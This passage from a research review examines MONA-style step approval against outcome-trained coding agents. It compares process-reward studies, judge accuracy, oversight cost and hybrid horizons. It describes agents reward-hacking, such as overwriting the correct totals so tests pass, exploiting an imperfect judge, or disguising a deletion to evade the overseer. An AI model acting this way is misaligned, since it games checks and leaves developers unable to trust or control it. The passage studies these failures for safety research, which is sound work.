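### The missing test on coding agents

MONA now appears in standard lists of remedies for cheating by agents. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends it against deception and criticizes outcome-only supervision for leaving an agent's intermediate steps unconstrained. Experimental support for using MONA on agents with long tasks has lagged behind such recommendations. No study published by early October 2026 seems to have trained a working coding agent with MONA and compared it with an outcome-trained one.

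The MONA team first tried more realistic settings, but they found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning, even the ordinary kind, to work on language models, so they limited themselves to two steps. They later said they expected multi-step training had become easier, but that the core members had moved on to other work.

They were right that it would become easier, as the outcome-trained coding agents described earlier show. Converting such a setup to MONA would take little new code. Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded attempt into single steps, added the approval score to each step's reward where the environment did not already include it, and then ran the usual update. The hard part is finding an overseer who can judge a command in the middle of a repair.

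A reader of the MONA paper asked whether an agent trained with its method on ordinary computer tasks would just learn actions that impressed the judge and achieved nothing. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, doubted it. He gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but it can see the mistake in the history, so it should then approve going back and clicking the booking link. Shah thought the agent would plausibly be somewhat inefficient and sometimes click the wrong link, but not be useless. He also recommended showing the overseer the screen immediately after each click, which would prevent many such mistakes. He did not say how the agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

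His example depends on mistakes that are easy to undo. If the billing agent runs a script that overwrites the customers' payment records, and the overseer approves it as carelessly as the click on the menu, it may be impossible to restore them.

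## What do experiments that add step rewards to outcome reward show?

Nobody seems to have trained a working coding agent with MONA, but many teams have given coding agents extra reward for good steps, called a process reward, and most report higher scores. Nearly all of them keep the reward for passing the tests and let it count for every earlier step, whereas MONA would remove that credit. Their experiments measure how much an agent gains in outcome-based training when the trainer also knows which steps were good. One team also trained a model with no outcome reward.

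### Why the outcome reward stays

These teams want to solve the credit assignment problem, so they look for a signal that shows which steps helped. They have little reason to give up the tests, which run quickly. In one training run timed in *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the final tests took about nine seconds per attempt, while the model spent more than five minutes writing.

Cui and colleagues warn that agents can exploit hand-written rules for scoring steps, and that a model's scores may not track whether the program works. DeepSeek's researchers rejected process reward models partly for the same reason. These teams see the test result as a check on step scores, while MONA's supporters think it teaches an agent to cheat over many steps. Both can be right, since an agent can exploit a step score in one step and rig a test over several.

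### Credit for finding files and fixing tests

Cui and colleagues reward visible progress. After each step $t$ they calculate a number called the potential:

$$\Phi_t=0.05\,N_t+0.2\,\big(p_t-0.1\cdot\mathbf 1[b_t>0]-0.5\,b_t\big).$$

$N_t$ measures how much of the relevant code the agent has found. The reference fix or notes in the dataset identify the relevant files. Each of these files scores 0.2 once its name appears in the agent's search results and 1 once the agent has read its contents, and $N_t$ is the average score. The term $p_t$ is the share of originally failing tests that now pass, and $b_t$ is the share of originally passing tests that the agent has broken. The 0.1 is a fixed penalty for breaking any passing test.

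The reward for a step is the change in potential, $r_t=\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}$. A step also gets a fading share of later changes:

$$C_t=r_t+0.2\sum_{u>t}0.9^{\,u-t}\,r_u.$$

Training adds $C_t$ to an outcome term, which is the attempt's final result minus the average result of the other 15 attempts at the same task. It also penalizes badly formatted output.

Suppose the billing repair involves two files, four failing tests and 100 passing ones. Reading the first file at step 40 earns 0.025. If the wrong edit at step 212 breaks one test, it loses 0.021, and undoing it earns that back. The correct edit at step 431 fixes all four tests and earns 0.2, and a step ten places earlier gets about 0.014 of that. If eight of the 16 attempts pass, every step in a passing attempt also gets 0.533 from the outcome term, so the wrong edit still ends up with about 0.51.

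The step credits can matter despite their small size because a step's credit has the same sign in every attempt. The outcome term is positive in some attempts and negative in others, so it roughly cancels out over many attempts for a step that barely affects the chance of success.

The idea comes from potential-based shaping, but it loses the guarantee that shaping can't change the best policy, because later changes in potential get a weight of only a fifth, which then fades. An agent still doesn't benefit from breaking a test to fix it later, since the breaking step loses credit immediately.

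Cui and colleagues get the test results by keeping a second copy of the project. Whenever the agent changes a file, they make the same change in the copy and run the hidden tests there while the agent keeps working. This added about two seconds per attempt.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 1,952 bug repairs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.6% to 59.4% with outcome reward alone and to 63.8% when step rewards were added. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, its score rose from 30.8% to 34.7% and 39.3%, respectively. The agent trained with step rewards took about 82 turns per task on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 116 after outcome-only training. Step rewards gave it an incentive to make progress early, which outcome reward doesn't provide.

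Removing the credit that flows back from later steps lowered the scores to 61.4% and 38.3%. Both are still above the outcome-only results, so rewarding a step for its immediate effect helped by itself. Every score comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, which inflates all of them, and Cui and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between training runs.

### Going back to try another action

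*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases step credit directly on final results. After an attempt, the trainer picks up to four steps, preferring edits and other commands the model was uncertain about. For each one, it restores the project to its state just before that step, has the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The step gets +1 if the original attempt passed and the alternative failed, −1 if the alternative passed and the original failed, and 0 if the results match. Other steps receive the usual outcome credit.

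For a given step, this credit is on average

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\mathbb E_{\tilde a}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the agent's chance of success after action $a$ and $\tilde a$ is a randomly chosen alternative. This is close to what a MONA overseer has to forecast, namely how much better one action is than another for the rest of the task. Li and colleagues measure it by playing the task out.

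A full run of the replay method on a 14-billion-parameter model used 321 GPU hours, against 188 for ordinary GRPO, so the researchers continued the GRPO run on the same machine until both had used the same wall-clock time. The replay method scored 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified and GRPO scored 36.7%. By then GRPO had made 58% more attempts than in its standard-length run, but they had added only 0.3 points. Assigning credit better for the same outcomes still helped when more outcome data had almost stopped helping.

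The method also made the agent more consistent, which matters more for long tasks than a higher peak. Li and colleagues ran eight attempts per task. The agent solved 23.9% of tasks all eight times, compared with 18.7% after ordinary training, and 57.7% at least once, compared with 53.8%. Its average success rate rose from 35.9% to 41.2%. By the calculation used earlier for Golubev and colleagues' agent, it succeeded on about 71% of attempts at tasks it solved at least once, up from 67%. Solving more tasks and solving them more consistently therefore contributed about equally to the rise in average success. These tasks ended after 50 turns, a tenth of the length of the billing repair.

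The same precision would make multi-step cheating easier to learn. In the billing example, moving the list of correct totals at step 120 raises the chance of passing from 50% to 90%. If the alternatives lead to honest repairs, replaying from step 120 gives the move an average credit of +0.4, even though nobody can see what it is for. Farquhar and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiment with a frozen model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training so closely tied to tests can lead a model to exploit gaps in them.

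### Scores for the whole attempt

Some process rewards don't judge steps at all. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use one model to write a rubric for each bug, covering which files the agent should look at, what kind of edit it should make, and whether it wastes steps on repeated checks. Another model then scores the finished attempt against the rubric. The abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, but in the method itself every step shares one score, $s$, between 0 and 1. The reward is

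$$R=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail},\\ \gamma+(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they pass},\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma=0.6$, a failed attempt earns at most 0.4 and a passing one at least 0.6. The rubric can therefore rank two failures or two successes, but it can never put an honest failure above a successful cheat. A billing agent that overwrote the correct totals would beat one that fixed the program except for a single test.

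Han and colleagues compared this with rewarding only the test result. On SWE-bench Verified, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.9% with the rubric compared with 36.2% without it, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% compared with 61.1%. The smaller model scored 37.8% before any reinforcement learning, so the test-only reward apparently made it slightly worse, and most of the rubric's advantage for that model came from avoiding that loss.

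A gain of this size could be noise in any one comparison. But Cui and colleagues and Li and colleagues both built their own versions of the method to compare with their own methods, using other models and benchmarks. Across the three teams, training with the rubric scored higher than GRPO on test results alone in all seven bug-repair comparisons, by 2.3 to 2.7 points. It also scored higher in Cui and colleagues' two comparisons on writing whole programs from a specification, by 0.6 and 2.9 points. A small real gain is therefore likely, though on bug repair it shrinks to between one and two points against Cui and colleagues' stronger outcome-only model.

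Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, found a smaller gain from step rewards. They first improved training on outcomes alone. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail, so they kept generating attempts, up to 16, until they could choose eight with three to five successes. This raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 61.4% to 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

Peng and colleagues then added a judge that reads the whole attempt and scores how well the agent checked its own work, for example by writing a test that reproduces the bug. These habits make up 85% of the judge's score and the fix makes up 15%. Peng and colleagues told the judge to mark an agent down for ignoring an error, but not just because one appeared. They also gave the judge the reference fix and the names of the hidden tests, which an overseer of new work wouldn't have.

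With the judge, the agent scored 69.7%, a gain of 0.6 points. The scores with and without the judge are each averages of three evaluation runs. If they vary from run to run as much as Golubev and colleagues' did, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The average score the judge gave rose steadily to 0.76 during training, so the agent did learn to behave in ways the judge scored highly, but any effect on the number of bugs it fixed was too small to detect.

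An earlier stage of the same work shows how easily knowledge of the outcome can influence step labels. To learn from failed attempts, Peng and colleagues asked a model to estimate the chance of success at each step, then trained their agent on the stretches where the estimate rose. In 98.9% of cases the estimates rose and then fell, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that they track real progress. But the model could see that the attempt had failed, so its estimates would probably have followed this pattern anyway.

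### When step rewards didn't help

Cui and colleagues also tested gated reward accumulation (G-RA), which gives small rewards for well-formed commands and sensible choices of tool, but counts them only if the final reward is high enough. Without the gate, step rewards can pull the agent away from the task. At 0.01 per well-formed command, a 500-step attempt that fixes nothing would earn 5 points, five times the reward for passing the tests. Under MONA, the agent couldn't gain by accumulating such rewards, because training never adds them together. But MONA couldn't use the gate, because the gate depends on the outcome.

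Even with the gate, G-RA scored 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 34.1% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 59.4% and 34.7% for outcome-only training that compared attempts in the same way. A well-formed command is weak evidence that the agent is fixing the bug.

GiGPO had helped Zhu and colleagues' small model on a grid, but it did no better than outcome-only training on software repairs, where attempts rarely reach the same state. A related method, GraphGPO, scored within half a point of the outcome-only model on both benchmarks. Cui and colleagues implemented both methods themselves to compare with their own, so better tuning might have helped.

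When Cui and colleagues increased the weights in the potential function that sets their step rewards, scores rose and then fell, most sharply when they gave too much weight to intermediate test results. They suggest that strong step rewards stop the agent from exploring. A repair that has to break several tests before fixing them would lose credit at the start.

With a smaller training budget, Li and colleagues' replay agent scored 36.2%, against 33.4% for ordinary GRPO. When restoring and replaying a state used four times as much of the budget, the agent scored 33.2% and lost its advantage. The test used one training run per setting. Restoring a code project is easy, but a research agent that has sent emails or run a laboratory instrument may be unable to return to an earlier state.

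### One run without the outcome reward

Peng and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation. The agent attempts the tasks itself, and training moves the probability it gives each word or piece of a word towards the probability that a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, gives it. The training signal for each piece comes only from its own comparison, so neither the test result nor anything the agent writes later affects it. This resembles MONA with the larger model as overseer, except that the larger model gives the probability that it would write the same thing, not an estimate of how useful the step is.

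The best version of distillation alone reached 66.1%, up from 61.4% before training. Outcome-only training reached 69.1%, so distillation achieved about three fifths of that gain. Combining the two gave 69.3%. The paper attributes the 69.3% to a method without outcome checks when discussing its main results, but its detailed results list it under outcome reward plus distillation.

| Method | Source of the extra signal | Outcome information in training? | Credit flows back? | Benchmark | Outcome-only → method |
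|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential, Cui and colleagues | Relevant files found, hidden tests fixed or broken | Yes, and hidden tests after every edit | Yes | SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% → 63.8% |
| Same | Same | Same | Yes | SWE-bench Pro | 34.7% → 39.3% |
| Replay, Li and colleagues | Final result after a different action | Yes | Yes | SWE-bench Verified, equal time | 36.7% → 41.7% |
| Rubric, Han and colleagues, 30B model | One score for the finished attempt | Yes | Yes | SWE-bench Verified | 61.1% → 63.5% |
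| Judge, Peng and colleagues | One score for the agent's checking habits | Yes, and the judge sees the reference fix | Yes | SWE-bench Verified | 69.1% → 69.7% |
| G-RA, run by Cui and colleagues | Rules about format and choice of tool | Yes, and it gates the step rewards | Yes | SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% → 57.9% |
| Distillation alone, Peng and colleagues | Larger model's probability for each piece of text | No | No | SWE-bench Verified | 69.1% → 66.1% |

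Only the last row gives direct evidence about replacing outcome reward, and a loss of three points is encouraging. But this is a favourable case, because a stronger model was available to copy, and that model may well have learned from outcome reward.

The other rows show that step information can improve outcome-trained agents by at most about five points when it reflects real progress on the task. They can't show how well the same information would work alone, because the outcome term corrects its errors. An agent trained only on Cui and colleagues' credit for finding files could earn all of it by opening the right files and then stopping.

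Cui and colleagues removed each ingredient of their method in turn, except the reward for the final result. Without that reward, their tests would give no information about most of the agent's turns. In the training run they timed, the agent changed the project in only about four of its 47 turns. An overseer would have to judge the other 43 or so by how useful they looked.

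## How accurately, and at what cost, can people or models approve steps?

The best language models agree with human experts on about four in five agent steps, and the experts agree with each other on about nine in ten. The models would probably do worse as overseers under MONA, because most of them could read what happened later in the attempt when tested, and a MONA overseer could not. The price of approval depends mainly on how much work counts as one step, and ranges from less than the price of the agent's own output to a thousand times as much.

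### How often judges get a step right

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 attempts by five language models at tasks such as searching the web, calling software functions and serving customers. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or harmful (−1). They agreed on 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion. At that rate, they would disagree on about 55 steps of the billing repair. They also had official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, which an overseer of new work would lack. A separate group relabelled 100 attempts without the models' suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps.

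The researchers then gave 20 language models the complete attempts and asked for the same labels. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps, but it correctly located the first error in only 65.8% of attempts.

Both scores are less impressive than they look. Calculating roughly from the benchmark's statistics, about 63% of its steps were helpful, so a judge that approved every step would score about 63%. Eight of the 11 open models scored lower. The first-error measure also counts the judge as correct on an attempt if neither it nor the experts found an error, so a lenient judge gets credit for flawless attempts.

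Judges tend to be lenient. Gemini and the strongest open model both labelled too many steps as helpful, often including neutral ones. If an overseer scores a pointless search as highly as a useful one, training on those scores won't favor the useful one.

The Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025) covers agents that operate a desktop computer. It counts a step as correct if it raises the chance that the whole task succeeds, which is close to what an overseer judges under MONA. The benchmark has 346 hand-labelled steps, chosen so that the good ones were not obvious and the bad ones looked reasonable. It mostly leaves out redundant steps because annotators could not identify them reliably. The best method used unanimous votes from several combinations of models and prompts. Of the steps it approved, 81.7% were good, and of those it rejected, 85.1% were bad.

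*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported 81.3% accuracy on the same steps, compared with 77.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5, a difference of about 12 steps. GPT-5's results varied more with the prompt. With one prompt it approved 92% of the good steps and 38% of the bad ones, and with another it approved 65% of the good steps and 14% of the bad ones. Overall accuracy changed by less than three points, but training with the lenient prompt would let an agent get away with many mistakes, while the strict prompt would discourage many useful actions.

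Shang and colleagues also tested their judge on CUAStepBench, where people labelled every step of an attempt rather than a selection of steps. The judge found 57.2% of the error steps, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were errors. No other judge they tested balanced the two better.

| Benchmark | Judge | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | Steps labelled as the experts labelled them | 81.6% |
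| AgentProcessBench | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | Attempts where the judge got the first error right | 65.8% |
| *CUARewardBench* | Shang and colleagues' judge | Selected steps judged correctly | 81.3% |
| *CUARewardBench* | GPT-5 | Selected steps judged correctly | 77.7% |
| CUAStepBench | Shang and colleagues' judge | Error steps found | 57.2% |
| CUAStepBench | Shang and colleagues' judge | Flagged steps that were errors | 30.6% |

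The fall from 81.3% to 30.6% may be partly due to how rare errors are. On the hand-picked steps, Shang and colleagues' judge rejected 73.9% of the bad steps and 12.2% of the good ones. If an agent made errors on five steps in every 100, the judge would flag about four of those errors and 12 good steps, so about a quarter of its flags would be correct. That share would be lower for an agent that made fewer errors.

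All of these tests are much shorter than the billing repair. The attempts in AgentProcessBench average between 3 and 16 steps, depending on the task and whether the agent succeeded. The Youtu-Agent Team accepted only attempts with fewer than 25 steps, to keep annotation costs manageable.

### Why an agent's step is harder to judge than a line of algebra

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes a small judge model tested on mathematics and agent tasks. The judge reads an attempt, reasons about it, labels every step and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. Training rewards only the prediction, but the step labels also improve. On mathematical solutions, the judge's score for finding the first mistake rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. On AgentProcessBench, its first-error accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two measures differ, so the scores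 are not strictly comparable, but the gain was much larger on mathematics.

The researchers' explanation is that a mathematical solution usually fails because a line in it is wrong, whereas an agent may fail because of something it didn't do. It may have gathered too little evidence or spent its turns exploring without result. In the billing repair, the agent could read 30 relevant files, make a sensible edit and stop without checking whether refunds still work. The repair would fail even though every step before the last deserved approval.

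An inequality in the paper makes this more exact. Let $Y$ stand for the correct labels of all the steps, $D$ for whether the attempt succeeded, $Z$ for the judge's written reasoning, and $R$ for what the judge has grasped before it starts to reason. $P_e$ is how often the judge is wrong about success. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the step labels. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about success before the judge reasons, $H_b(P_e)$ is a penalty for the judge's mistakes about success, and $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about success that would remain if the judge knew the correct label of every step. In mathematics this last term is close to zero, because a solution with no wrong lines reaches the right answer. In agent tasks it can be large, which makes the guarantee weak or empty.

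The inequality concerns judges that learn from outcomes, but a large remainder is a problem for any overseer who only checks steps for mistakes. MONA's scores can do better because they forecast success. An overseer who keeps a list of unfinished work can spot an omission when the agent declares the work finished, and give that step a lower score.

Some steps are also hard to judge when they happen. Fan and colleagues note that the value of a neutral step often shows only later, for instance when the agent uses or ignores a document it retrieved. Similarly, Shang and colleagues note that the next screenshot shows whether a click worked, but the click's purpose may become clear only several actions later.

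Even labels calculated from outcomes can be unreliable. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, trained a process reward model for an agent that writes tests to expose a bug. To label each step, they had a model complete the attempt eight times from that point, and they called the step good if the success rate was at least 90% of the rate before it. If a harmless step leaves the chance of success at 50%, this rule would still label it bad about 40% of the time, because two samples of eight often differ by luck. Gan and colleagues therefore kept only attempts in which another model agreed with every label. This makes the labels cleaner but probably also removes many of the steps that are hardest to judge.

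### A lunar lander trained on a model's comparisons

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) got much worse results training an agent on a language model's judgements than on perfect judgements. The agent played LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. Yu added a requirement, stated only in words, that the craft finish on the left half of the landing pad.

Eight attempts started from the same position. Every 20 steps, the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, read a short description of what each attempt still running did from then until it ended, including whether it crashed, and ranked the attempts. The actions in that 20-step window received credit according to the ranking. Because the credit depended on everything that happened later, this was outcome-based training with a model's ranking in place of a numerical reward, rather than step approval.

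| Source of the comparisons | How often | Landed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, from the true objective | Every step | 96% | 2% |
| Perfect, from the true objective | Every 20 steps | 92% | 2% |
| Model judge, original descriptions | Every 20 steps | 0% | 100% |
| Model judge, fuller descriptions | Every 20 steps | 27% | 30% |

The 92% figure is the fair comparison for the model judge because both sets of rankings came every 20 steps. In the last row, the other 43% of attempts ran out of time. The landing rate varied widely across the five training runs.

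Yu had tested the judge before training, and it had picked the craft that landed on the left in 98% of pairs. But early in training almost every attempt crashed, so the judge had to decide which of two crashes was better. The original descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs touched the ground, so a near-landing could look like a high-speed impact. With those details added, the judge ranked clearly different crashes correctly 78% of the time, up from 74%. On crashes of nearly equal quality it was right 53% of the time, close to guessing.

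The same thing could happen to an overseer of coding agents. If its developers tested it on nearly finished repairs, they would learn little about how it scores the muddled attempts of an agent that has just started training. The overseer might still find individual steps easier to judge than complete failures, though Yu did not test this. For example, a judge could recognise that a craft falling fast should fire its main engine without having to decide which of two crashes was better.

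Training with the judge did teach the agent the added requirement to finish on the left. Of the attempts that did not crash, 99% finished there, compared with 52% for an agent trained on the game's ordinary reward.

Yu also found that the judge was better at comparing attempts than at scoring them. In a separate test without training, two Gemini models agreed with the true ordering in 64% to 66% of pairs when they ranked or compared attempts, but in only 55% to 57% when they gave each attempt a mark from 0 to 10. About half of the marks tied. Under MONA, an overseer could compare several candidate actions from the same state instead of scoring each one alone, although nobody has shown that comparison is also more accurate for actions.

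The kind of error mattered more than the number. When Yu reversed a random 25% of otherwise perfect comparisons, the agent's final score in ordinary LunarLander fell from 262 to 70. When the same share of errors fell mostly on near-ties, the score was 258. Random reversals average out in theory, but they halve the training signal without reducing its noise, and the agent had a fixed amount of practice. Subtracting a learned estimate of each position's value restored the score to 259.

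### Training hard against an imperfect judge

A benchmark measures how a judge scores a sample of steps that agents happened to take. Training then changes which steps the agent takes, and favours the ones the judge overrates. Suppose there are ten tempting but wrong ways to proceed at some point in the billing repair, and the judge approves each with probability 26%, as Shang and colleagues' judge did with the bad steps on the desktop benchmark. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is

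$$1-(1-0.26)^{10}\approx 0.95.$$

An agent that tries all ten will probably find one that works on the judge and then keep using it. The judge's accuracy on the original sample won't change.

In one variant Yu tested, a model learned from comparisons of outcomes to score each action in its state, and the agent was trained on those scores alone. This resembles step-level approval with a one-step horizon, except that the model learned from outcomes. The agents controlled two simulated robots, one that runs (HalfCheetah) and one that hops (Hopper). They learned fastest with this variant for about 1.2 million steps, then got steadily worse.

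By the end, the running robot scored 798, compared with 1,481 for an agent trained directly on the observed comparisons. The hopping robot scored 522, compared with 1,881. Throughout the decline, the scoring model's accuracy on pairs of states stayed at about 67%, so a developer who monitored only that accuracy would have seen no warning. Yu concludes that the agent exploited the model's errors about actions, which a test on states does not measure. These were small neural networks in simulators, and a language-model overseer may have fewer such weaknesses because it starts with general knowledge. But Yu's scoring model kept learning from the agent's latest attempts, which should have protected it.

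Developers of language-model agents guard against errors in step scores by keeping the outcome in the reward. Gan and colleagues add step scores only when the finished test exposes the bug and predicts the right output, because their process reward model may misjudge attempts unlike its training data. Shang and colleagues add step scores to the outcome reward, and their 7-billion-parameter agent completed 34.5% of desktop tasks, compared with 30.4% with outcome reward alone and 22.6% before training. A judge that is wrong about one step in five can therefore still help when a reliable check on the result corrects it.

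MONA loses that correction, and its one-step horizon doesn't stop the agent from exploiting errors within a single step. This may have happened to a mild degree with Peng and colleagues' coding judge, described earlier. The judge's scores rose throughout training, while the number of bugs the agent fixed barely changed.

More training doesn't always make a judge better at checking steps. *Inducing Process Supervision* found that one of its weaker models kept getting better at predicting whether a solution was right, while its step labels improved early and then got worse. The model had apparently learned to predict correctness without checking the steps.

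### The price of approving every step

The reader who asked Rohin Shah about computer-use agents also sketched a possible training run for one. The agent writes 10 trillion tokens, divided into a trillion actions of 10 tokens each. For every action, one model argues in favour, another argues against and a third decides, together writing 10,000 tokens. The overseers would write 10 quadrillion tokens in all, 1,000 times as many as the agent.

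Shah replied that if actions were that small, each step should contain perhaps 100 of them. If $J$ is the number of tokens the overseer writes per step, $n$ the number of actions in a step and $k$ the number of tokens per action, the overseer writes

$$\frac{J}{nk}$$

tokens for each token the agent writes. With $J=10{,}000$, $k=10$ and $n=100$, that is 10. Shah also thought that agents at this level would not need a debate, and that a person or a single model could judge them. The last column below assumes a model that writes 500 tokens per judgement.

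| Actions per step | Steps to judge | Overseer tokens per agent token, with debate | Overseer tokens per agent token, single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 billion | 100 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 10 | 0.5 |

These figures don't include reading the history. Suppose each action in the billing repair, together with its result, adds 1,000 tokens to the history. An overseer who rereads the whole history before scoring each of the 500 actions reads about 125 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for one who rereads and scores once every 100 actions. A developer can reduce the cost of rereading, but not eliminate it, by storing the processed history instead of recomputing it each time.

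Developers can also save money by having the overseer judge only a sample of steps. With a one-step horizon, each step is a separate training example, so the developer can train on just the one step in 100 that the overseer judges. This cuts the cost of the debates from 1,000 times that of the agent's output to 10 times, without making the steps larger. The agent would still get about five scores from each 500-step attempt, compared with a single test result under outcome training. But the overseer would usually miss rare and important steps, such as the wrong edit at step 212.

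Testing outcomes takes far fewer resources than approving steps, and took only seconds per attempt in the run that Cui and colleagues timed. If an overseer writes 10 tokens for each token the agent writes, a developer who can generate a fixed number of tokens can run only about one eleventh as many attempts as with outcome training. This may matter less late in training, since Li and colleagues' outcome-trained agent gained almost nothing from extra attempts.

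Paying people to judge every step would cost too much. Fan and colleagues needed more than 17,000 judgements for their benchmark, from people with at least a degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. They don't report the cost, but if each judgement took two minutes and an expert cost $60 an hour, a judgement would cost $2 and the benchmark about $34,000. At the same rate, judging 10 billion steps once would cost $20 billion, and $10 million would cover one step in 2,000.

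Human labels are more affordable when used to train and check a model that does the judging. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled attempts, or about 6,800 steps, and its accuracy on the other 200 attempts rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Labelling the 6,800 steps would cost about $27,000 at the assumed rate. Some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks, because the benchmark has five attempts at each task and the training and test attempts may share tasks.

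### How large should a step be?

Larger steps require fewer judgments, and they may also be easier to judge accurately. Shang and colleagues had a model divide each attempt into groups of actions that served the same subgoal, such as opening a menu and changing a setting. Judging actions within these groups gave the 81.3% accuracy reported above. Treating the whole attempt as one group lowered accuracy to 75.7%, and using fixed windows of five screenshots lowered it to 73.7%. With either alternative, the judge approved about half of the bad actions, compared with a quarter when it used subgoals. Because the judge saw how each group turned out, these results are better evidence for scoring finished subgoals than for scoring plans in advance.

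Yu's results also favour fewer, more thorough judgements. Comparing all the attempts in progress every ten steps used about 10% of the possible comparisons and kept at least 99% of the final score in both games tested. Comparing one random pair of attempts at every step used about 15% of the possible comparisons and kept only 81% of the final score on the running robot.

The drawback is that one score then covers many actions, which brings back part of the credit assignment problem. With 100 actions per step, the billing repair has five steps, and the third step, actions 201 to 300, includes both the wrong edit and its removal. An overseer who sees that the project is no better at the end of that step than at the start might give it a middling score, which would apply to both actions. The agent could still learn to recover from errors, since attempts in which it removed the edit would score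 higher than those in which it did not. If each step were a single action, the overseer would have to recognise the value of removing the edit when judging that action alone.

Larger steps also weaken the protection against cheating. In the earlier example, the agent moved the list of correct totals at action 120 and overwrote it at action 350. With 100 actions per step, these still fall in different steps, so training doesn't reward the first action for what the second achieves. If the agent overwrote the list at action 150 instead, both actions would fall in the same step, and the overseer would have to recognise the trick. An overseer who scores only at the end of a step also can't stop the agent from deleting payment records in the middle of it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want steps kept small.

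Steps therefore need not all be the same size. Long steps could group searches and file reads together, while the agent would need the overseer's approval before running any command that deletes data, changes a test or sends a message. If the billing repair contained five such commands, the overseer would make about ten judgements instead of 500. The rule for identifying risky commands should not rely on the agent's descriptions of them. Shang and colleagues' grouping model uses the agent's statements of what it is doing, and an agent in training could learn to describe a harmful command as part of a harmless subgoal. A fixed list of commands would be harder to evade, although an agent could still hide a deletion inside a script it wrote 50 actions earlier.

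## Can a mixed design keep the reliability and the safety benefit?

A mixed design can probably keep some of the reliability and some of the safety benefit, but nobody seems to have tested one on a working coding agent. A developer could use outcome reward within short stretches of a task and approval between them. The developer could also let the overseer see more of what happens, or use outcome reward for some tasks and approval for others. Each of these options makes some multi-step reward hacking possible again. How much depends largely on how few steps a hack needs.

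### Looking ahead a fixed number of steps

Farquhar and colleagues give an objective that lies between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]+r^{A}\big(s_{i+M+1},\pi(s_{i+M+1})\big)\Big).$$

The sum has $M+1$ terms, so a horizon of 50 steps means $M=49$. At step 101 of the billing repair, the trainer would add up the immediate rewards of steps 101 to 150. It would then add the overseer's approval of the position at step 151 and of the agent's next move there. This approval stands in for everything that follows.

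The billing repair has no real reward until the tests at step 500, so the sum of real rewards is zero for most of the task. The agent spends 50 steps trying to reach a position that the overseer will rate highly. A developer could add rewards for intermediate results that a program can check, such as a script that reproduces the double charge.

Because the window in this formula moves with the agent, rewards beyond a step's window can still influence that step indirectly. Step 101 is trained on rewards up to step 150, but the agent's behaviour at step 150 is trained on rewards up to step 199. Farquhar and colleagues find the effect hard to predict, though they think it is probably more benign than ordinary reinforcement learning. A trainer can avoid it by fixing the window's boundaries, so that step 101 counts 50 steps and step 150 counts only itself.

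### Ten stretches of 50 steps

Suppose the trainer puts boundaries after steps 50, 100, 150 and so on, and trains the agent until it gets the highest score it can expect on every stretch. Suppose also that the overseer's score for each end position is within 0.002 of the true chance of completing the repair from there. Each stretch then works like one very large step. The derivation for single steps gives a loss of at most $2\times0.002$ per stretch, so the worst case for the whole task is

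$$2\times 0.002\times 10=0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. (The tests judge the last stretch, so the exact figure is 3.6.) With approval at every step, the same scoring errors would give a bound of 200 points, which guarantees nothing.

| Length of stretch | Judgements per attempt | Worst-case loss, scores off by 0.002 | Attempts needed to evaluate a stretch's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 500 | No guarantee | – |
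| 10 steps | 50 | 20 points | About 20 |
| 50 steps | 10 | 4 points | About 1,400 |
| 250 steps | 2 | 0.8 points | About 2 trillion |

The last column applies Emadi's lower bound with $\eta=0.9$, so up to nine tenths of the evidence about a step remains after each later step. Longer stretches give a better guarantee but make it harder for the agent to learn which steps helped. With $\eta=0.996$, 250-step stretches would need only about 20 attempts.

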